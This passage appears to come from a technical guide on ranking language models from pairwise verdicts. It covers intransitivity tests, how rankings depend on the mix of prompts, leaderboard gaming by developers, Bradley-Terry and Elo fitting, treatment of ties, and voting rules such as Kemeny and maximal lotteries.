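2. Take any three items in that order. If the first item's win rate over the last is lower than the larger of the two intermediate win rates, record the shortfall. Otherwise record zero. The average over all triads is the strong-transitivity deficit.
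3. Fit a curve on which the win rate never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. This curve represents a single noisy ordering.
4. Use the curve to simulate the whole experiment 1,000 times, and calculate the deficit each time. The p-value is the share of simulated deficits at least as large as the real one.

This procedure is a bootstrap test with the curve as the null hypothesis. Chawla and colleagues rejected the single noisy ordering in nearly all cases. Position bias and differences in wording do not explain the result, because the deficits remained significant when they analyzed one wording and one presentation order at a time.

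The departures varied greatly in size. On the choices about whom the car should hit, OLMo 3 7B's deficit was typically about 9 percentage points larger than noise would produce. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's excess was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but negligible in practice.

A significant deficit doesn't show that there is a cycle. In the example with win rates of 70, 80 and 60 percent, the deficit is 20 points and there is no cycle. The formula can also miss a real cycle. In the worked example, the average win rates put the models in the order B, A, C. B's win rate against C is 75 percent, which is higher than B's against A (35 percent) or A's against C (40 percent), so the deficit is zero. To detect cycles, an evaluator should test the links directly.

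Some of the violations involve cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices come from a mixture of several internally consistent orderings. Their statistical model gives each ordering a weight and draws one at random for each comparison. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 cities, two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent put Denver third, while the main ordering put it 41st.

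The mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering in most cases. The largest gains were on half-lives and on whom the car should hit, and there was little or no gain on jokes and populations. However, in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found essentially one ordering, even though the test had rejected a single noisy ordering there too. Those violations must have another cause, possibly noise that differs between items, which can break strong transitivity even when there is only one ordering.

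These results come from language models judging jokes, cities, isotopes and people, so they do not show how often rankings of language models contain cycles. But the explanation is easy to apply to a fixed dataset. If the judge compares every pair of models on each prompt and is consistent, we can read the different orderings directly from its judgments, without a statistical model. In the worked example, the orderings come from the three kinds of prompt, and the weights are their shares of the dataset.

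### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether cycles in people's choices are real. In 1969, Amos Tversky published an experiment in which eight people chose between five gambles, where larger prizes had smaller chances of winning. Each person saw every pair 20 times, mixed with other choices so that they would not remember earlier answers. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. He found cycles and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

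Regenwetter and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one of Tversky's violations statistically significant. The second is that the majorities across a person's repeated choices can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent order at every moment, because that order can change between choices. The repeated choices play the same role as the prompts in the worked example.

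They propose a different test. If every choice comes from some consistent order, the choice rates for any three options must satisfy the triangle inequality

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

This inequality is equivalent to the 200 percent limit on a three-model cycle. For up to five options, a mixture of orders can produce a set of choice rates if and only if every such inequality holds.

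| X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z | Left side of the inequality | Cycle | Could come from a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 75%, 40% | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 70%, 80%, 60% | 0.90 | no | yes |
| 90%, 90%, 70% | 1.10 | no | no |
| 80%, 80%, 30% | 1.30 | yes | no |

The worked example, in the first row, meets the limit exactly. The third row has no cycle, but no mixture of consistent orders could produce it. If X is above Y 90 percent of the time and Y is above Z 90 percent of the time, both must hold at least 80 percent of the time, so X must be above Z at least that often.

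In Tversky's data, six of the eight people broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, even though Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers as likely to choose intransitively. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on 18 people without selection, using three sets of gambles. Only one person violated the inequalities significantly, on two of the three sets. Two significant results out of 54 tests are about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level.

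Counting violations would have been misleading here, because several small violations can be weaker evidence than one larger one. One of Tversky's participants broke six inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, while another broke only one with a p-value of 0.20.

These results suggest that genuine intransitivity is rare, but they do not rule it out. In simulations, the test detected 77 percent of violations, which Regenwetter and colleagues consider high. But they drew the simulated choice rates evenly from all those outside the limits, so many of the violations were large, and the test would probably detect small ones less often. It also cannot detect intransitive preferences whose choice rates satisfy the inequalities.

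More recent evidence uses the time people take to choose. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) builds on the finding that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If someone chooses X over Y 60 percent of the time but is much quicker when choosing Y, the choices of Y may reflect a stronger preference, and Y may be the better option on average. The method therefore counts X as preferred only if, for every time limit, the person chose X within that limit at least as often as Y.

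They applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles, one with 60 participants and one with 30. On average, it could determine the preference for every pair in 21 percent of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54 percent in the second. Of these, 19 and 14 percent, respectively, were genuine cycles. People often accepted a series of small reductions in the prize for slightly better odds, then preferred the original large prize to the final small one.

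According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can explain these cycles, even if the preferences change from one choice to the next. This conclusion assumes that response time within a pair reflects only the strength of preference. If people are sometimes quick for other reasons, such as habit, the method could report a cycle that does not exist. The evidence still makes some genuine intransitivity more likely, because response times provide information about the preferences themselves, whereas the triangle inequality only tests whether transitive preferences are possible.

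The same method would probably not find a genuine cycle in the worked example. A's answers are far better than C's on 40 prompts, while C's are only slightly better on the other 60. A judge who decided clear cases faster would choose A more often within a short time limit, even though C wins more often overall. The method would therefore leave that pair undecided.

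## How the order depends on the dataset

The sign ordering compares models on one mix of prompts, and a different mix can give a different order even if no model changes. Suppose the worked example had 55 prompts of the first kind, 25 of the second and 20 of the third, instead of 40, 35 and 25.

| Comparison | Mix of 40, 35 and 25 | Mix of 55, 25 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 to 35 | 75 to 25 |
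| B against C | 75 to 25 | 80 to 20 |
| A against C | 40 to 60 | 55 to 45 |

With the new mix, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no longer a cycle. The models' answers to each kind of prompt are no better or worse than before.

By the condition for a cycle given earlier, when one kind of prompt makes up more than half the dataset, its order becomes the overall order. If all possible mixes were equally likely, each of the three orders would occur a quarter of the time, and the remaining quarter would produce a cycle. Whoever chooses the prompts can therefore put any of the three models first, and whether A is better than C depends on which prompts are used.

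### Rank changes between kinds of prompt

Real rankings also change with the kind of prompt. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025 on prompts of which about 30 percent concerned programming. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models by win rate in each. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five in that category, although none was in the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

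Some of this variation is noise. Models average fewer than 100 votes per category, and samples that small lower the correlation even if the true ranking is the same everywhere. But noise can't explain MiniMax-M1's result in mathematics. It won 138 of the 168 comparisons that had a winner, a win rate more than eight standard errors from its results in other categories.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, put confidence intervals on such rank changes. For ten models from the same collection of votes, they estimated how each of ten category tags raises or lowers a model's strength. Grok-4 ranked last for complex coding prompts and first for creative prompts, and each interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding (interval 1 to 3) and ninth for creative prompts (4 to 10).

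Many other differences remained unresolved. On prompts tagged only for technical accuracy, Grok-4 could have been anywhere from first to tenth. The method also assumes that the effects of several tags add up. Grok-4's last place on complex coding, which combines six tags, depends on this assumption, since it ranked fifth on prompts with the coding tag alone.

Changing the prompts can reverse the order of two leading models. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports scores from December 2025 in which Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 1460 to 1465 on general prompts, but led by 1545 to 1440 on difficult prompts from expert users. On the Elo scale, these gaps correspond to Opus beating Grok about 49 percent of the time on the general prompts and 65 percent on the expert ones. Adding one expert prompt for every 20 general ones would put Opus ahead.

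People who submit prompts to a public leaderboard can exploit this dependence. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that adding prompts of a kind that suits a model can raise its rank by up to 15 places. They warn that the skew carries over if someone later reuses the prompts to test other models.

### Reporting by kind and reweighting

Evaluators can show how the order depends on the dataset by publishing a separate win matrix for each kind of prompt, along with the number of prompts and the error bars. Arena, for example, offers rankings by category and by occupation.

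A reader with a particular use in mind can then reweight the results. If pₖ is the win rate on prompts of kind k, and wₖ is the share of that kind in the intended use, the win rate for that use is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Suppose a dataset has 450 programming prompts, on which X beats Y 60 percent of the time, and 150 writing prompts, on which X wins only 40 percent. X's overall win rate is 55 percent. For a firm whose requests are 20 percent programming and 80 percent writing, X's win rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 percent, so Y is ahead.

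Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few prompts now count for a lot. With nₖ prompts of kind k, the standard error is

√( Σ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ )

Reweighting raises the standard error from about 2.0 points to 3.2, as if the dataset had about 230 prompts instead of 600. The 95 percent interval for X's reweighted win rate is 37.7 to 50.3 percent, so the firm can't be sure that Y is better for its purposes. Collecting more writing prompts would help. The firm should also fix the weights before looking at the results, because someone who adjusts them afterwards can often find a mix that favours a preferred model.

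The formula requires each prompt to belong to exactly one kind. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Arena's own category tags overlap, so a prompt about a programming exercise in mathematics might count twice. Jung and colleagues avoided this by assigning each prompt to a single topic, and built a tool that lets users choose topics, set their weights and see how the ranking changes. Reweighting still cannot correct for differences within a topic, such as when the firm's writing tasks are all legal letters and the dataset's are all poems.

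*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates a separate set of model strengths for each prompt. To rank models for a firm, it predicts every pair's win probability on each of the firm's past prompts, averages each pair's probabilities across the prompts, and fits one Bradley-Terry model to the averages. The ranking depends on how well the method predicts preferences on prompts nobody has voted on.

### Removing the most influential verdicts

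Another way to test how much an order depends on the data is to count the fewest verdicts that would have to be removed to reverse it. In a direct comparison without ties, this number is the winner's margin plus one. C beats A by 60 to 40, so removing 20 of C's wins produces a tie and removing 21 puts A ahead by 40 to 39. Reversing A's win over B takes 31 removals, and reversing B's win over C takes 51.

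When a ranking uses Bradley-Terry strengths, the calculation is harder because every vote can affect the gap between the top two models, including votes on other pairs. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. To test first place, pair the leader with each of the other models and start with the closest rival.
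2. For each vote in the dataset, estimate how much the gap between the two strengths would change without it. This influence score comes from a linear approximation, so there is no need to refit the model for each vote.
3. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit such as 1 percent of the data.
4. Remove them, fit the model again exactly, and check whether the order has really changed. If it hasn't, move on to the next pair.

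The last step is an exact refit, so every reported reversal is real. The table below gives the number of votes whose removal changed the top model. The smallest number needed could be lower, because the search can miss reversals or remove more votes than necessary.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
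| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. Removing them moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. Such losses have a large effect because a vote changes a model's strength in proportion to how far the result differs from the predicted probability. If the Bradley-Terry model gives GPT-4 a 95 percent chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so the loss counts 19 times as much. Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which rated both as untypical of what users would prefer.

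Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, where the lead passed from GPT-4 to Claude-v1, has a more robust ranking because of its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. These may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also has only six models, and the number of removals needed to change the leader depends heavily on how close the top two are. On Chatbot Arena, the top two were versions of the same model with nearly equal scores. Even in a ranking of basketball teams, Huang and colleagues changed the leader by removing 17 of 109,892 games.

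Worst-case removal is also a poor measure of random error. Reversing C's lead over A requires removing 21 percent of the prompts, a far larger share than for any dataset in the table, yet that lead narrowly fails the sign test. A lead of 5,200 to 4,800 on 10,000 prompts has a p-value below 0.0001, but removing 401 prompts that the leader won, about 4 percent of the total, reverses it. The share that must be removed depends on the size of the lead and barely changes with more data at the same win rate.

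Huang and colleagues also removed 1 percent of the votes at random, 100 times per dataset. The Chatbot Arena leader under human voting stayed first in 77 trials, and the leaders of all the other datasets stayed first every time. Removing 1 percent of independent votes at random typically moves a result by only a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that loses its place in 23 of 100 trials probably leads by less than that. The top two were therefore statistically tied, which ordinary error bars would also have shown. The other leaders may not have significant leads either, since a lead of a third of a standard error would survive nearly every trial.

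Worst-case removal is still informative when a ranking has error bars. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, and removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. The method is most useful for finding the verdicts that a result depends on, so that someone can read them. It also suggests what could happen if an evaluator filtered out suspicious votes, since such filters don't remove votes at random.

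### Testing several versions

Developers may also choose which models to submit after seeing how they do on the prompts. The top scorer among many equally good versions will look better than it is. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. Besides the 27 private versions from Meta already mentioned, they counted ten from Google between January and March 2025. The developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned.

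To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to keep the better score still benefits from the noise. With intervals of this width, the higher of the two scores should be about six points above the model's true score on average.

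The size of the advantage with more versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It also argued that finding a developer's best model is part of what a good benchmark should do. This is fair where the versions really differ, although the winner is then the best version for this mix of prompts.

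New votes remove the bias gradually. A score that includes 3,000 votes from private testing keeps about 60 percent of its original bias after 2,000 new votes. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score was provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows several private versions, and marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". A fixed dataset never gets new votes, so the bias stays until someone tests the chosen version on other prompts.

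### Uneven sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena showed some models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of comparisons on their busiest days, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience.

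Uneven sampling doesn't by itself favour the models that appear more often if the calculation corrects for it, as Arena says its own does. Those models do get narrower error bars, and their developers receive more user prompts. Retiring models while the mix of prompts is changing is a more serious problem. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model retired before the change has votes only from the old mix, while the models that stayed on the site have votes from both.

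Singh and colleagues simulated comparisons among four models on two kinds of task. Model B had a 90 percent chance of beating model D on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The first thousand comparisons came mostly from the first kind and the next thousand mostly from the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the order of the remaining models, even though no model's abilities had changed. The win probabilities were invented, so the simulation shows only that such changes can happen. The same problem affects any stored batch of votes in which different pairs of models answered different prompts. An evaluator can avoid it by comparing every pair on the same prompts, or at least on the same mix of tasks.

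### Tuning to the prompts

A developer who knows the prompts can also train a model to do well on them. In the worked example, suppose C's developer learns which 40 prompts C does worst on and trains C to memorise excellent answers to 26 of them. C then beats B by 51 to 49 and A by 86 to 14. It moves to the top of the ranking without getting better at other prompts of the same kind.

Training on prompts similar to those in the dataset may be enough to improve a model's results. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with GPT-4o as judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

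| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, where the models learned the peculiarities of the test instead of improving generally. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test with a model as judge, so the gain does not show what would happen with live human votes. Arena-Hard is still a relevant example for rankings on a fixed dataset.

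The evidence suggests overfitting but is incomplete. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay the same while a model gets better at writing answers that people like. A better test would measure whether the gain carries over to open-ended prompts from a different source.

A live site is less exposed, but its prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts their own models received in December 2024 came in again word for word in January 2025. Evaluators with a fixed dataset can keep part of it secret and use that part only for the final comparison. But developers learn something about the secret part each time evaluators report results on it, so it needs replacing from time to time.

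### Stored answers written by other models

All the win rates so far come from answers that the ranked models wrote. Many collections of preferences instead contain pairs of answers from other models, along with a person's choice between them. Developers sometimes test a new model on these pairs by measuring its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which it assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. This test requires no new verdicts, but a model can rank other models' answers well and still write poor answers itself.

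Suppose a new model writes a good answer to some prompt 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 0.1 percent of the time and a bad one the other 98.9 percent. If the dataset pairs the good answer with the mediocre one, the new model ranks the pair correctly because it gives the good answer ten times the probability, even though in use it would almost always write a bad answer.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn this problem into a general argument. They set two conditions for any score that measures how well a model does against a chosen opponent:

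1. If there is only one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always give the same answer, a higher probability that the judge prefers the model's answer must mean a higher score.
2. Scores must average in proportion to frequency. If a model answers like X 30 percent of the time and like Y 70 percent, its score must be 0.3 times X's plus 0.7 times Y's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and for mixtures of the opponent's answers.

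Every model is a mixture of single answers, so the second condition breaks any comparison down into cases with one prompt and one answer from each side. The first condition determines the score in each of those cases. The overall score must therefore be the average, over the prompts, the model's own answers and the opponent's answers, of

h( probability that the judge prefers the model's answer )

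where h is some increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it weights answers by how often they occur in the dataset, instead of how often the model would write them. Zhang and Ranganath also cite experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in which ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

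The second condition also affects how to combine several answers to the same prompt. Suppose model X wins 60 percent of the comparisons on each of two prompts and none on a third. Its average win rate is 40 percent, but if the evaluator first picks a winner for each prompt, X wins two prompts to one. The average is the better measure of how often a user would prefer X's answer.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects the preference data, but this holds only if one accepts both conditions. A user who mainly wants to avoid very bad results on any kind of prompt has good reason to reject simple averaging. The choice of h, the function applied to each win probability before averaging, can also change the order. Suppose X beats the opponent 60 percent of the time on every prompt, while Y beats it 99 percent of the time on half the prompts and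 15 percent on the rest. X has the higher win rate, 60 percent against 57, but Y scores higher if h converts each probability to log-odds.

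## Turning a win matrix into a ranking

A dataset and a set of verdicts determine the win matrix, but an evaluator still needs a rule to turn it into a ranking. When the sign ordering is transitive, it can serve as the ranking. For A, B and C, the sign ordering forms a cycle, and the standard rules put different models first.

### One opponent or all of them

In the worked example, each choice of baseline puts a different model first. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline on real models by using each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 percent of the models had the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the place of 61 percent of the models. Matching exact places is a strict standard, because a model that moves up five places shifts five others. Some of the movement is also probably noise. But this win matrix had no cycles, so a baseline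 ranking can be unstable even when a consistent order exists.

The simplest way to avoid choosing a baseline is to average each model's win rates against all its opponents. B averages 55 percent, A 52.5 and C 42.5. The order B, A, C differs from all three baseline rankings, and it puts B above A even though A beats B by 65 to 35. The average measures how often a model would beat an opponent chosen at random from the list, and B comes first because it beats C so often.

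Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies it to language models by treating each question as a voter that ranks the models. If every prompt in the example gives two points to the best answer, one to the second and none to the worst, B gets 110 points, A 105 and C 85, the same as their total wins.

Xu and colleagues combined a round robin with the Bradley-Terry model and adjusted for length. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 percent with AlpacaEval's single baseline to 96.4 percent. Kendall's tau rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent, so the number of model pairs ranked in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons, so part of this small gain may come from less noise rather than from the variety of opponents.

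### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength θ and sets

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. The fit looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable:

1. Write down the likelihood, the probability of all the verdicts given the strengths. For the example it is P(A beats B)⁶⁵ × P(B beats A)³⁵ × P(B beats C)⁷⁵ × P(C beats B)²⁵ × P(C beats A)⁶⁰ × P(A beats C)⁴⁰.
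2. Take the logarithm and see how it changes as one strength rises. The slope for A is A's actual number of wins minus the number the strengths predict, which is 100 × P(A beats B) + 100 × P(A beats C).
3. Start with all strengths at 0, so that each model should win 100 of its 200 comparisons. A won 105, B 110 and C 85, so the surpluses are 5, 10 and −15.
4. Raise or lower each strength according to its surplus. Newton's method, a standard way of doing this, divides the surpluses by 75 here and gives 0.067 for A, 0.133 for B and −0.200 for C. The predicted wins are now 104.96, 109.92 and 85.12, and one more step removes nearly all of the remaining error.

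Only differences between strengths matter, so by convention they add up to zero.

At the best fit every slope is zero, so each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A stronger competitor has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so in a balanced round robin, where every pair has the same number of comparisons, it has more predicted wins. The model therefore ranks competitors in a balanced round robin by average win rate.

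The individual pairs can fit badly even though the totals are exact.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 65% | 48% |
| B beats C | 75% | 58% |
| C beats A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 points too low, which is the size of the cyclic part of the win matrix calculated earlier. On two of the three links, the model predicts the wrong winner. Okahara and colleagues explain that such a fit moves towards the best transitive approximation of the data. With a balanced design, we can read the strengths as a summary of the part of the win matrix that scores can explain, but the model still mispredicts the individual pairs.

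Even without a cycle, the top-ranked model may be the wrong one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can beat every other model head-to-head and still not come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55 percent of the time, and Y beats Z 90 percent of the time. X's average win rate is 55 percent and Y's is 67.5 percent, so Y comes first. That is the right answer for someone who cares about results against the whole field, but not for someone choosing between X and Y.

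### How Elo differs

The Elo system uses essentially the same formula for the win probability, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The difference is that it processes the verdicts one at a time. After each comparison, a model's rating R changes to

R + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the ratings predicted, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32 and the two ratings are equal, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

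Recent results therefore count for more than old ones. This makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for models with fixed answers. If Elo processes the example's prompts in the order of the original table, with K at 32, it finishes with the ranking C, A, B, which is also the ranking on each of the last 25 prompts. If the kinds of prompt come in reverse order, it finishes with A, B, C.

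*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffled the same outcomes many times. At a true win rate of 60 percent, the better model stayed clearly ahead. Near 50 percent, the two models' Elo ratings kept crossing, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles made them stable.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that, even if the preferences contain cycles, there is exactly one set of ratings that Elo updates leave unchanged on average, and that it is the maximum likelihood Bradley-Terry fit. If the comparisons come in random order and the steps are small, Elo therefore ends up near the Bradley-Terry strengths. Many published "Elo scores" are Bradley-Terry strengths on the Elo scale. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for questions about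 scientific literature, calculates its scores this way because ratings updated after each comparison can depend on the order of the comparisons. In the example, B would have 23 points, A 12 and C −35.

The evidence on which method predicts new results better is contradictory. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Chatbot Arena votes, where some pairs meet much more often than others. Elo had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 and the Bradley-Terry model 0.82. On a second dataset, both scored 0.87. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found Elo less accurate when predicting each vote from the earlier ones on three collections from the same site. Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points behind its three rivals, which included an online version of the Bradley-Terry model. On a fixed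 dataset there is little reason to use Elo anyway, since all the verdicts are available at once.

### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. The usual remedy is to count each tie as half a win for both sides. Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. In Davidson's version from 1970, with a = e^θ_X and b = e^θ_Y, the probability of a tie is

ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

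and the rest of the probability goes to X and Y in the ratio a to b. The number ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 1, equal models tie a third of the time, and models whose strengths differ by 2 tie about a quarter of the time. An older model by Rao and Kupper assumes that the judge cannot see differences below some threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that in both versions, ties become more likely as the strengths get closer.

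Tang and colleagues found little sign of this in real votes. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes in their three collections were ties, but the gap in rating between two models made almost no difference to how often people declared a tie, except when the gap was widest. Ties depended more on the prompt. They were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Leaving ratings unchanged after ties made predictions 0.5 to 3 percent more accurate on average, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included ties.

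Dropping ties from a fixed dataset never changes the winner of a pair, because wins and losses stay the same, but it can change the size of the lead. In the earlier example with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, it raises the win rate from 60 to 67 percent. This can change rankings that average win rates or fit a strength to each model, so evaluators should report how they treated ties.

### Voting rules

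Each prompt acts like a voter, so any voting rule that works from pairwise results can rank the models. Copeland's rule scores each model by the number of opponents it beat minus the number it lost to. In the cycle among A, B and C, each model wins once and loses once, so all three tie. The rule uses only which model won each pair, not the margin, so it can't break the tie.

The Kemeny rule picks the order that agrees with the most verdicts.

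| Order | Verdicts in agreement (of 300) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 |
| B, C, A | 75 + 60 + 35 = 170 |
| C, A, B | 60 + 65 + 25 = 150 |
| B, A, C | 35 + 75 + 40 = 150 |
| A, C, B | 40 + 65 + 25 = 130 |
| C, B, A | 25 + 35 + 60 = 120 |

With three models in a cycle, this means overriding the narrowest win, here C's over A. The result can depend on a few prompts. If three of the 40 prompts with the order A, B, C had the order B, C, A instead, A's lead over B would shrink to 62 to 38 and C's lead over A would grow to 63 to 37. A's win over B would then be the narrowest, and the Kemeny order would be B, C, A, with A last instead of first.

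Minimax ranks models by their worst loss. A's worst loss is by 20 prompts, B's by 30 and C's by 50, so minimax ranks A first. This suits a user who wants to avoid a model that some rival clearly outperforms, but it ignores each model's other results.

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a place. Imagine a game in which two players each name a model without knowing the other's choice. A random prompt then decides which model gives the better answer, and the player who named it wins. Always naming A is a bad strategy, because an opponent who expects it will name C. The maximal lottery is the mixture that no opponent can beat on average. In a cycle of three models, each model's share is proportional to the margin of the result between the other two:

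- A's share comes from B's lead over C, 75 − 25 = 50.
- B's share comes from C's lead over A, 60 − 40 = 20.
- C's share comes from A's lead over B, 65 − 35 = 30.

The margins happen to add up to 100, so the shares of A, B and C are 50, 20 and 30 percent. Against A, this mixture wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 50 percent of the time, and it also wins 50 percent of the time against B and against C. B has the highest average win rate but the smallest share, because its large win over C helps only when the opponent picks C.

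Nash averaging, a related method, scores each model by how well it does against the lottery. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it in 2018, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). A, B and C each score 50 percent, so they tie again.

If one model beats every other, Copeland, Kemeny, minimax and the maximal lottery all put it first, and the lottery gives it a share of 100 percent. The lottery can therefore change abruptly. Suppose C beats A by only 51 to 49 and the other two results stay the same. C's share is then about 37 percent. If A wins 51 to 49 instead, A has beaten both rivals and C's share falls to zero. Khalaf and colleagues describe this sensitivity and propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of users. When they grouped Chatbot Arena votes by prompt language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability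 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over four models.

Each rule has an advantage that the others lack, and none is best for every purpose. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that social choice theorists have not agreed on a best voting rule.

### Copies and uneven match-ups

Developers often release several versions of a model, and a good ranking of the other models should not depend on how many versions there are. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating clone invariant if adding an exact copy of a competitor changes no existing rating and the copy gets the same rating as the original. They point out that simple averages and Elo lack this property, while Nash averaging and maximal lotteries have it.

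The next table adds an exact copy of one model to the worked example. The copy ties with its original and has the same win rates against the other models, so it shares the original's rank.

| Method | A, B and C alone | With a copy of B | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, Bradley-Terry | B, A, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Copeland | three-way tie | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A |
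| Minimax | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | the same, with B's share split | the same, with C's share split |

Adding a copy of B moves B out of first place in the average, because A now has two opponents that it usually beats. Adding a copy of C moves A from first place to last in the Kemeny order, because A's loss to C now counts twice. A baseline ranking never has this problem, since adding a model does not change the other models' win rates against the baseline.

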